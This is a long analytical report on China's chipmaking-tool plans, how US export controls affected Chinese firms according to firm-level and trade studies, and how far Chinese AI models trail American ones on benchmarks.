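The earliest plan is *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, from China's State Council, the country's cabinet. The State Council argued that importing technology without absorbing it weakens a country's own research, and that in areas critical to the economy and security "core technologies cannot be purchased". The plan still left room for imports, since its definition of "indigenous innovation" included improving on foreign technology after learning how it worked. Xinhua's *China maps out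 plan for science development* (2006) gives the overall target of reducing reliance on foreign technology to 30% or less by 2020. The National Research Council's *China's Medium- and Long-Term Plan* (2012) lists large-scale chip manufacturing among the plan's engineering "megaprojects", alongside large aircraft and nuclear reactors.

In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry, and The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) gives their targets in English. Chinese fabs were to mass-produce 32/28 nm chips by 2015 and 16/14 nm chips by 2020. The goals for chipmaking tools were more modest or vaguer. Key tools for 65–45 nm chips were to be running on production lines by 2015, and Chinese equipment was to enter "the international procurement system" by 2020, which presumably meant that foreign chipmakers would buy it.

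The government set up a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, to help pay for this. DIGITIMES reported a planned size of 120 billion yuan, or $19.3 billion. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), the fund's backers included the finance ministry, state-owned banks and other state-owned companies, and similar provincial funds had tens of billions of dollars more.

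The Big Fund's first phase, from 2014 to 2018, mainly built chipmaking capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push*. The second, from 2019, added a focus on advanced chipmaking tools, and the third aims for a supply chain with no foreign links. The fund did back some toolmakers early, including AMEC, a maker of etching tools, in which it bought a stake in 2015.

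That September, the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, which was under a Chinese vice premier, set more exact targets in its *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015). Made in China 2025 was the government's programme for ten industries. The roadmap repeated the 2014 goal for 16/14 nm chips. It listed multiple exposure and EUV as chipmaking techniques that fabs should master and, under a separate heading for equipment, immersion and EUV machines that Chinese companies should build. It also called for policies on the "introduction, digestion, and absorption" of technology, so its planners still expected Chinese firms to learn from imports.

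### What became of the targets

| Target | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production of 16/14 nm chips | 2020 | Met by SMIC, with foreign tools |
| Chinese firms supply 50% of tools for 90–32 nm chips | 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
| Chinese firms supply 30% or 50% of tools for 20–14 nm chips | 2025 | Probably missed |
| Chinese-made immersion DUV machines | 2025 | Late: production began in 2026, and fabs are still testing the machines |
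| Chinese-made EUV machines | 2030 | A prototype emits EUV light but has not printed a wafer |

CSIS gives the target for 20–14 nm tools as 30%, while the chart in the English translation of the roadmap gives 50%. Progress is usually measured against the lower figure, which China appears to have met. Local toolmakers won 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry-association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

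But the 35% covers all tools, including those for chips much older than 20 nm. Gregory Allen found in a 2024 CSIS study of the toolmaking industry that Chinese tools went almost exclusively to older production lines. The local share of tools for 20–14 nm chips was therefore probably well below 35% and may have missed even the lower target.

China also missed its target for chip production, which was to meet 70% of domestic demand by the end of 2025. It met about 30%, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But SMIC's 7 nm chips of 2022 surpassed the 2015 roadmap's most advanced manufacturing goal of 14 nm, even though SMIC's tools were designed for 14 nm and above, as ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) describes. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein concluded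 in 2024 that China would probably beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

SMIC could outpace Chinese toolmakers because it used foreign tools. The latest proposals suggest that the toolmakers are still far behind. In March 2026, thirteen Chinese industry executives published a five-year roadmap to 2030 that called for stable production at 14 nm and a 7 nm test line using only Chinese equipment (summarised by TrendForce, 2026). SMIC has made 14 nm chips with foreign tools since 2019, so the 14 nm goal presumably refers to production with Chinese tools.

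### Chinese-made lithography machines

Lithography is the weakest part of the Chinese tool industry. Chinese companies supply more than 40% of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese fabs buy, but only 18% of the lithography tools, and most of those are for packaging or older chips. As of 2025, the most advanced scanner that state-backed SMEE mass-produced was a 90 nm-class non-immersion machine. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has used it in production.

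A different company, Shanghai Aishengna, reached production first. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023, and it has begun making immersion machines with engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that it plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that it had delivered the first five by the end of July and that fabs were starting to test them.

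Five machines is very few compared with the about 130 immersion machines that ASML ships in a year, but less so compared with the 12 to 58 that SMIC needs for advanced chips. Twenty-five Chinese machines would be a useful reserve if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing its machines in China. However, SMIC would have to share them with CXMT and another contract chipmaker, Hua Hong, and the Chinese machines are unlikely to run as well as ASML's. The *Financial Times* has compared Yuliangsheng's design with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or the alignment accuracy that multi-patterning requires.

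The machines also depend on foreign parts. Many of their critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have held this year's output to about five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the projection lenses in the leading machine come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing systems are Chinese, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Even if that is right, the figure can mislead, because a scanner missing only its lens still cannot print. Tighter controls on components could therefore still slow the Chinese machines as well as the foreign ones.

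Huawei is trying to solve the coordination problem by investing in lithography suppliers and persuading fabs, including SMIC, to try their machines. Stanciuc quotes a Bernstein analyst who calls this "a project management role" that the industry had lacked. In a March article reported by the Oman Observer, Chinese chip executives likewise wrote that an ASML EUV machine has 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, and that China has made progress on several of the main parts but struggles to combine them.

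Engineers in a Shenzhen laboratory completed an EUV prototype in early 2025, using some components from old ASML machines. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).

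Chinese EUV light sources are still much weaker than ASML's. In the same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source and said it was three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, and ASML's production machines use about 600. Each patch of a wafer needs a certain dose of light, so with everything else equal, a 15-watt machine would print about a fortieth as many wafers an hour as ASML's.

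In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed South Korean specialists who see such announcements partly as a way to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Jo reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. That may be too pessimistic, given the money and people involved, but a machine that prints a few test wafers in 2030 would meet the roadmap's target without giving SMIC much extra capacity.

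### ZTE, Huawei and YMTC

Between 2018 and 2020, making its own chipmaking tools went from one of China's many ambitions to an urgent need. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from selling chips and other parts to ZTE. The next month Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent, said that "without microchips and operating systems, we can't compete competently". When Washington restricted Huawei in May 2019, Xi Jinping visited the starting point of the Communist army's 1934 Long March and declared that China was beginning a new one, as the South Korean journalist 박 (2026) recounts in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*.

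The second phase of the Big Fund followed that year, with its new focus on tools. In August 2020 the State Council issued a new package of support for chips and software, which SESEC (2020) summarises. It had issued similar packages twice before, so this was partly a continuation.

The clearest evidence of a change inside a company comes from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American suppliers, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full-time. It also formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC until 2022. Seven years after the campaign began, YMTC is aiming for 70% Chinese tools and still needs foreign ones for its advanced products, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

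So the motive changed before the 2022 rules, but after the US had begun restricting other companies. YMTC was afraid that Washington would do the same to it, since Fujian Jinhua, in the same industry, had lost its American engineers only months earlier. YMTC's campaign is good evidence that the October 2022 rule did not start China's move away from American tools, though it does little to show that the move would have happened as quickly if Washington had never restricted anyone.

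The episode also makes it hard to separate the effects of chip controls and equipment controls on China's desire for a supply chain free of American companies. ZTE and Huawei lost chips, software and other parts rather than chipmaking machines, and their experience alarmed the whole Chinese technology industry. Even if Washington had never restricted chipmaking equipment, cutting off those two companies would have given Chinese leaders much of the same reason to want one.

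### The case that the controls sped up localisation

In CSIS's paper on localisation, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell accept that China's plans are old but argue that they were not working. Despite years of subsidy, Chinese toolmakers had only about 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The three attribute the rise to a change in customers' behaviour. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* likewise argues that the controls led to rapid domestic substitution, and adds that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones abroad.

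The mechanism is believable. A new tool has flaws that show up only when a fab runs thousands of real wafers through it, and the fab loses money on every wafer the tool spoils. A fab that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to accept that loss, whatever the government wants. A control, or the fear of one, makes the Chinese tool worth testing, and the toolmaker uses the results to improve it. Subsidies alone cannot easily get fabs to do this testing.

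Market share probably exaggerates the effect, though, because a control raises the Chinese share even if Chinese companies don't sell any more tools. If a market has 90 foreign tools and 10 Chinese ones, and a control removes 45 of the foreign ones, the Chinese share rises from 10% to 18%. Purchases of foreign tools also fell back in 2025 after fabs had stockpiled. If total spending dropped by a tenth that year, a rise in share from 25% to 35% would mean that Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by 26%, rather than the 40% it would be with flat spending.

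Chinese toolmakers have still grown. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020, though some of that comes from equipment for batteries and solar cells. Tools also take years to develop, so some of the sales since 2022 must come from work that began after the US ban on sales to ZTE, or earlier. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required companies adding chipmaking capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers, which will raise those suppliers' share of the market whatever the US does.

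The same controls made some of the toolmakers' work harder. Until October 2022, the toolmakers could usually buy American components and hire American experts. Research spending and company-level studies are a better way than market share to judge which effect was larger.

On balance, the controls probably made Chinese fabs adopt Chinese tools sooner, mostly for older chips. Shivakumar and his co-authors also write that the equipment controls effectively limited China's ability to make chips beyond 7 nm in the near term. They and Allen agree that the controls held back advanced chipmaking, but disagree about the effects on toolmaking and over the long run.

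### Solar cells and electric cars

Allen argues that China can replace foreign suppliers even without export controls, and his main evidence comes from other industries. The United States put no controls on equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Naura is a leading Chinese supplier of machines for solar cells as well as for chips.

Foreign business actively helped China's electric car industry. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018, and its Shanghai factory eventually bought more than 95% of its parts locally. Those suppliers now sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors, where most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work. Allen sees a parallel with the American toolmakers, which before October 2022 trained the staff of advanced Chinese fabs and sometimes did contract research for them.

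These cases show that Chinese companies can become less dependent on foreign suppliers even when those suppliers are free to sell. They also suggest that selling advanced equipment can teach future competitors. But they cannot show how quickly Chinese chip tools would have improved without controls, because solar equipment is much less complex and its customers take less risk with a new supplier. A poor tool in a solar factory may make slightly worse panels, while one bad step among the hundreds in an advanced fab can ruin every chip on a wafer.

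Solar cells and electric cars are also famous because China succeeded in them. The 2006 plan's large-aircraft project produced the C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023 with engines from a French-American company. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) found that China met or exceeded many of its targets across the programme's ten sectors and missed others. Examples drawn only from the industries where it fell short could make China's dependence on foreign suppliers look permanent.

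The chip-tool industry's own past is a closer comparison. From 2006 to 2018 the Chinese government funded local tools, while Chinese fabs could buy all but the most advanced foreign ones. Local toolmakers grew quickly from a tiny base but stayed small. This is some evidence that fabs needed a shock before they would switch to local tools. We can't tell from it whether the shock had to be equipment controls or whether ZTE and Huawei losing access to chips was enough.

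### What the plans imply about chip output

Suppose that without controls a fab would install 120 machines, 100 foreign and 20 Chinese, and that controls reduce the foreign machines to 60. If Chinese toolmakers would supply 20 with or without controls, the fab ends up with 80 machines, a third fewer. If the controls push Chinese toolmakers to supply 60, the fab still has 120.

The more likely China was to develop its own chipmaking tools without the controls, the less those tools can count as offsetting the foreign machines that the controls took away, because China would otherwise have had both. China's earlier plans therefore weaken both the claim that the controls caused indigenisation and the claim that indigenisation cancelled out the controls. Unless those plans were about to succeed, they are a reason to think the equipment controls mattered more, contrary to the argument that the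 controls mattered little because China already planned to make its own tools.

Chinese etching and deposition tools already have a large share of the market, and a US control on such a tool loses its effect once a Chinese version is good enough for advanced chips. But most of the Chinese tools now in fabs are used on older production lines, and an advanced fab still needs a complete set of tools.

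The controls may not have reduced output by much. Their effect depends on how many useful machines they kept out, and foreign toolmakers went on selling China most of what it wanted after 2022. EUV machines were the exception, because the Dutch government blocked all of them. The 2015 roadmap called for a Chinese EUV machine by 2030, so even if everything had gone to plan, SMIC would have spent eleven years without the machine it tried to buy in 2019.

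## Whether controls sped up or slowed Chinese firms

Market share doesn't reliably show whether the controls helped or hurt Chinese companies, so economists have compared restricted firms with similar unrestricted ones. Several studies found that companies on the Entity List lost revenue or filed fewer patents, while Chinese companies able to replace their American suppliers gained. Most of the studies cover the Entity List or an older rule on many kinds of goods, so their results don't separate the effects of losing chips, machines and other goods.

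### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences compares the change in firms listed under the controls with the change in similar unlisted firms over the same years. Chinese technology companies were growing quickly anyway, so comparing listed firms only with their own past would mislead. For example, if listed firms go from 100 patents a year to 110 while similar unlisted firms go from 100 to 122, the listed firms file more patents than before but about 10% fewer than if they had kept pace. That 10% shortfall is the estimated effect of listing.

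The estimate is causal only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the control. Researchers check whether the groups did so before the control, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it holds for later years. The firms the US government lists tend to be larger and more inventive than average, so most studies match each one with an unlisted firm of similar size, industry and patent record. SMIC and Huawei matter most to AI chips, but China has no unlisted company that resembles either, so the method works worst for them.

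Comparing firms before and after a control also assumes that they didn't react in advance. A company that expects to be put on an export-control list and buys years' worth of tools, as CXMT did, will look unusually busy before the control and less harmed after it.

Comparing listed firms with unlisted ones also assumes that the controls don't affect the unlisted firms, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that American suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. After Washington restricted one of their Chinese customers, suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those firms would pass goods on to the restricted one. If unlisted firms are harmed too, the comparison understates the harm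 to listed firms.

Difference-in-differences also misses anything that affects both groups equally. If the controls led Beijing to subsidise the whole chip industry, listed and unlisted firms would both benefit, and the estimate would miss that benefit. Firm-level studies therefore can't measure the total effect on China, however good their data.

### What happened to listed firms

The strongest evidence that being put on the Entity List harmed firms' innovation comes from a World Bank study, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). It used patent records from 2006 to 2021 for about 28,000 Chinese firms, and compared firms that were added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%. Weighted by citations from later patents, the fall was 14.0%, so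 quality seems to have declined along with quantity.

Patenting fell only at firms that had earlier worked with American inventors, and may have risen at the others. Losing contact with American experts therefore seems to have mattered more than losing American parts. If so, the rule that keeps American engineers out of advanced Chinese fabs could do more damage than the value of their service contracts suggests. However, patents are only indirect evidence about what happens on a production line.

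Patent counts are also an imperfect measure, because a listed company has less reason to file patents in countries where it can no longer sell. Cao and colleagues found a marked fall in international applications. The US also listed the firms they studied before it listed SMIC, and well before the October 2022 rule.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied research spending, which a company can change faster than its patent output. They used 2015–2022 data on manufacturing and information-technology companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and matched each company that Washington listed from 2018 on with a similar one it had not listed. Research spending did not change significantly. Total assets fell about 6%, and government subsidies rose about 23%.

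The fall in assets may explain why some earlier studies, which divided research spending by assets, found that listed firms became more research-intensive. If assets fall by 6% and research spending stays the same, that ratio rises by more than 6%. This explanation is tentative, because the fall in assets was no longer statistically significant when Hayakawa and Yang used a second method. They could also follow firms for only about a year after listing, and there may be a moderate effect even where they found no statistically significant one.

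Another possibility is that state subsidies kept research spending steady. The increase in subsidies went mainly to companies whose licence applications the US reviews with a presumption of denial. Companies whose applications it reviews case by case built up their inventories instead.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports by far the largest losses. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They compared 149 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted firms in the same industries, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. They found no significant effect on profits or solvency.

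Restricting a company's purchases doesn't necessarily reduce its sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest that listed firms may have lost sales because their products were worse without American components, because they couldn't fill all their orders, or because customers saw the listing as a warning.

There are good reasons not to apply the 58% to China's chip industry. Before listing, the average firm in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan and 640 employees. The toolmaker Naura had nearly forty times that revenue in the first nine months of 2025. The sample also covers only about an eighth of the listed Chinese entities. It includes only those that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any that closed quickly.

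Some of the revenue that listed firms lost may have stayed in China. A listed firm can move its business to a new company with another name, and the accounts that Albertson and colleagues used do not show whether this happened. The Huawei-backed start-ups next door to listed fabs show how easily it could. Each such move would look like a collapse in the listed firm's revenue, even if the same people kept doing the same work at the new company.

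### Gains for Chinese suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted Chinese firms shifted from American to Chinese suppliers. They used records of customer and supplier relationships up to late 2023 from the data company FactSet, and compared restricted Chinese firms with unrestricted ones that also bought from the United States. In the three years after the restriction, the restricted firms formed roughly 50–60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter, while the total number of suppliers hardly changed.

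Existing suppliers in allied countries benefited too, with revenue 14–17% higher than at similar firms. Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example.

The firms could still have lost out even if their number of suppliers held steady, because a new supplier counts the same as an old one even if its product is slower, breaks down more often or costs more. FactSet also relies heavily on company filings and press releases, where a restricted firm has an obvious reason not to mention its remaining American suppliers.

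Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain when a company they supplied was added to the Entity List. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied share prices around the announcements of these listings. Shares in the companies' Chinese suppliers (a sample of 126) rose 3.48% more than market movements would predict, and shares in their American suppliers (a sample of 160) fell 2.93%.

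They also found more innovation at listed firms, at their Chinese suppliers and at 413 competitors that had imported the same American goods. State-owned companies led the increase among the suppliers and competitors. The result for suppliers is fragile because an early draft from January 2025 reported that their patenting had fallen. The share-price result is firmer because it appears in both versions, but it measures what investors hoped for rather than what the suppliers achieved. The finding for listed firms is based on only 46 companies and conflicts with the World Bank's, which came from a larger group and an earlier period.

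### The military rule of 2007

Researchers can study an older control over a longer period. In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The bureau had proposed covering 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a consultation. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

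The rule cut the affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States by almost 90% and from the whole world by 55%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected firms then increased research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%, compared with the other importers. The number of patents granted also rose, which suggests that firms weren't just filing worthless applications, although grants are a weaker test of quality than the citations that the World Bank economists used.

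Among Chinese companies that made the restricted goods and supplied the affected firms, patent applications for related technology rose by 361%, from about one a year for every fifty companies to about one for every eleven. Applications remained uncommon despite the large proportional increase.

The comparison is better than most, because the 18 dropped products had nearly made the list. But officials decided partly on how easily China could buy each product elsewhere, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. Electrical machinery was also prominent among the restricted goods, and makers of telecoms equipment and computers were filing patents especially fast between 2007 and 2011, according to research that Hayakawa and Yang cite. The main comparison does not fully remove such industry-wide trends. When Liu and colleagues matched affected firms more closely with similar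 ones, they still found an increase in patents, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

Another weakness of the estimate for suppliers is that it uses tax records from 2014 to work out who supplied whom in 2007. A company that developed a good substitute in 2010 and then won an affected firm as a customer would therefore count as an existing supplier. This could make suppliers look more inventive than they were, because the 2014 records are more likely to include companies that succeeded.

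Even if the research effect is real, the rule did not necessarily leave the affected firms better off. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. A company that hires engineers to redesign a product around a missing part will spend more on research and may file more patents, but the product may be no better than one made with the imported part.

### Chips and machines in the trade data

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the only study here that estimates separate effects for chips and machines, and the effects it estimates are on trade. It uses monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024 to measure how exports of restricted products to China changed, compared with exports of the same products to other countries and of unrestricted chip-related products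 to China. It covers only four sets of US rules that applied to all Chinese buyers, and leaves out the Entity List.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US rules |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | Down 21.6–36% |
| Machines from the United States | No significant change |
| Chips from the six other economies | No significant change in value |
| Machines from the six other economies | Up 66.2% |

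American chip exports fell, while Chinese fabs bought far more machines from elsewhere. Purchases rose 139% from the European Union, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan. The average rise drops from 66% to about 37% in a stricter calculation that adjusts for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products.

Bonnet and colleagues interpret the increase as an unintended effect of acting without allies. This is plausible, but much of the increase was probably stockpiling. It was largest after the rules of late 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands had just adopted their own controls and Chinese buyers expected more. A fab that buys a machine in 2023 instead of 2026 gets it sooner but doesn't end up with more machines.

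The customs categories are also too broad to show what happened to the most advanced goods. The five restricted categories of machines include tools for older chips, so strong sales of those tools could hide a complete halt in sales to SMIC's advanced lines. Machines that American companies make in Malaysia or Singapore also count as exports from those countries.

The same problem affects chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a processor shipped directly from there to China counts as a Taiwanese export, and one inside a server falls into a different customs category. For AI, the 25.8% fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China may be more informative than the American figure, but both are averages over huge numbers of ordinary chips. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of only 4–7% would cause the same fall in American chip exports, yet the ban on Nvidia's best processors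 is far more restrictive than such a tax.

### Why the results differ

Many of these results are compatible, because they describe companies in different positions.

| Study | Whose results it measures | What the control restricted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Listed firms | Almost all American goods and technology | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed firms with traded shares | Almost all American goods and technology | No clear change in research |
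| Albertson and colleagues | Mostly mid-sized listed firms | Almost all American goods and technology | Much lower revenue |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Chinese suppliers of listed firms | Their customers' American supplies | Higher share prices |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers and their Chinese suppliers | 59 product categories with military uses | More patents, slightly lower sales |

When a listed firm loses its best supplier, a Chinese competitor of that supplier gains a customer. Cao and colleagues found both effects by mapping which technologies build on which. Patenting rose modestly in the fields that listed firms draw on but fell in the fields that draw on listed firms' work, so the gain upstream came with losses for the firms that were meant to use the new technology.

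The kind of product matters at least as much. Most of the 59 categories in the 2007 rule covered goods that several companies could make, and a determined Chinese engineering firm might copy or design around one in a few years. A 49% increase in a Chinese firm's research budget would not soon produce an EUV machine, which only ASML can make. The 2007 results are a reasonable guide to what happens when China loses access to a valve, pump or fairly simple etching tool, but a poor one for advanced lithography.

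Government policy has also changed. Private companies drove the response to the 2007 rule, while state-owned companies led the increase that Liu, Ruan and Zheng found among suppliers and competitors. One likely reason is that after 2018 Beijing treated each new American restriction as a national problem and paid firms to solve it. If so, the response to a control now depends on both how much the Chinese government will spend and how badly companies need the missing product.

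For advanced chips, the evidence is consistent with the controls slowing Chinese fabs and speeding up development at their Chinese suppliers. The slowdown comes first because a fab loses access to a foreign tool at once but may wait years for an equally good Chinese one.

### Chinese toolmakers' research and sales

The controls brought Chinese toolmakers customers but also restricted their access to American components and expertise. Research spending at eight of these toolmakers grew fast both before and after the controls, according to Allen's CSIS study.

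Since spending was already rising, only a change in its growth rate could be an effect of the controls. Suppose spending had been growing by 30% a year and the controls raised that to 35%. After three years, spending would be almost two and a half times its original level, but only 12% higher than it would have been without the controls. Anyone who looked only at the years since 2022 would greatly overestimate the controls' effect.

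The years before 2022 are also an imperfect baseline, because they include the reaction to American measures against ZTE and Huawei. Steady growth through 2022 could mean that the October rule had little effect on toolmakers' research, or that earlier restrictions had already produced much of the response. Allen's series is evidence against a sudden jump in 2022, but it doesn't rule out that American pressure since 2018 mattered a great deal.

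Naura's revenue has grown fast, and local companies won 35% of Chinese fabs' tool purchases in 2025, but neither figure measures how much the tools have improved. A more useful measure would be how many Chinese machines SMIC runs on its 7 nm lines and how many good wafers they process between breakdowns, but SMIC doesn't publish those numbers.

### How a study could separate the two controls

None of these firm-level studies separates the effects of equipment controls from those of chip controls. A firm on the Entity List loses American chips, machines, parts and software at once, and the 2007 rule covered both machinery and electronics. The October 2022 rule restricted chips and tools within two weeks of each other, so comparing the years before and after it can't separate their effects either.

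One possible study would compare Chinese companies that make types of tool restricted by foreign governments with those that make types Chinese fabs could still import freely. The chip controls increased demand for Chinese chips, and so for every type of tool needed to make them. If research spending or sales grew faster for the restricted types, the difference would be evidence of the equipment controls' added effect. The main weaknesses of this comparison are that Naura and other large companies make many types of tool, and that Beijing may direct its subsidies to the same types that Washington restricts.

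Another study design would use dates when only one kind of control changed. In August 2022, the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, about six weeks before it restricted tools for advanced fabs. In April 2025, it stopped sales of the H20 without changing the equipment rules. In the summer of 2023, Japan and the Netherlands restricted only tools. Researchers could measure how the share prices of Chinese toolmakers, fabs and chip designers moved around each date, as Liu, Ruan and Zheng did for the Entity List. But investors may treat a new chip control as a sign that tool controls will follow, so this method would not fully separate the two effects.

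To measure how the controls affected chip output, researchers would need records from inside the fabs. They could track how many working dies came from production lines that relied heavily on newly restricted tools and compare them with lines that did not. The comparison would cover only a few plants and would have to account for engineers moving tools and parts between lines.

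## How much the shortage of computing power slowed Chinese AI models

Since 2023, the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, although Chinese developers have far less computing power. Estimates made in 2026 range from almost no gap to eight months, depending on the tests. Chinese developers might have caught up without the controls, so a small gap doesn't prove that the controls had little effect.

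### Three uses of computing power

Developers use computing power to train models, run research experiments and serve users. The final training run needs thousands of chips in one place, exchanging data for weeks. With half as many chips, a developer must train for twice as long or train a smaller model. But the run is temporary, so a company can set aside nearly all its best chips for it, and a shortage may have little visible effect on the finished model.

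Before the final training run, researchers test designs and data on smaller models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing power. A company short of chips tests fewer ideas, which slows its later progress. It can avoid some of this slowdown by copying methods that have worked elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

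Running a model for users takes computing power every day, and more as users arrive. A company without enough chips has to limit access, raise prices or steer users to a smaller model. Since late 2024, leading models have also written out long chains of reasoning before answering, and more computing power at this stage improves the answer, according to The Wire China. A shortage can therefore lower the quality of the answers users get even if the model itself is excellent.

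Chinese chips are better suited to running AI models than to training them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that replacing one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips for running models, but eight to ten for training a leading model. Running models depends more on memory speed, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia than it is in arithmetic speed. Training also requires keeping all the chips synchronized.

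The controls are only one reason for the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites a lack of capital, especially at start-ups. A company that cannot afford more Nvidia chips would still lack them if Washington allowed the sale.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The figure of seven months comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The gap is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and the highest-scoring model has always been American.

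OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8. Three leading Chinese models released between September and December that year, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, score between 144.6 and 145.3, so they still trailed o3 more than seven months after its release. However, the plausible ranges for o3 (144.5 to 148.8) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (141.0 to 147.2) overlap. OpenAI's best score rose by only about three points between April and August 2025, so an error of two points could change the estimated lag by more than two months.

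A month's lag also represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024. At that pace, seven months brings as much progress as about 13 months did before.

A US government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a similar method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

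p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times as high. The gap varies greatly from test to test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
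| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, non-public (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. One reason this differs from CAISI's result may be that developers tune their models to well-known tests, or that the test questions end up in the training data. Another is that the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but CAISI chose its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

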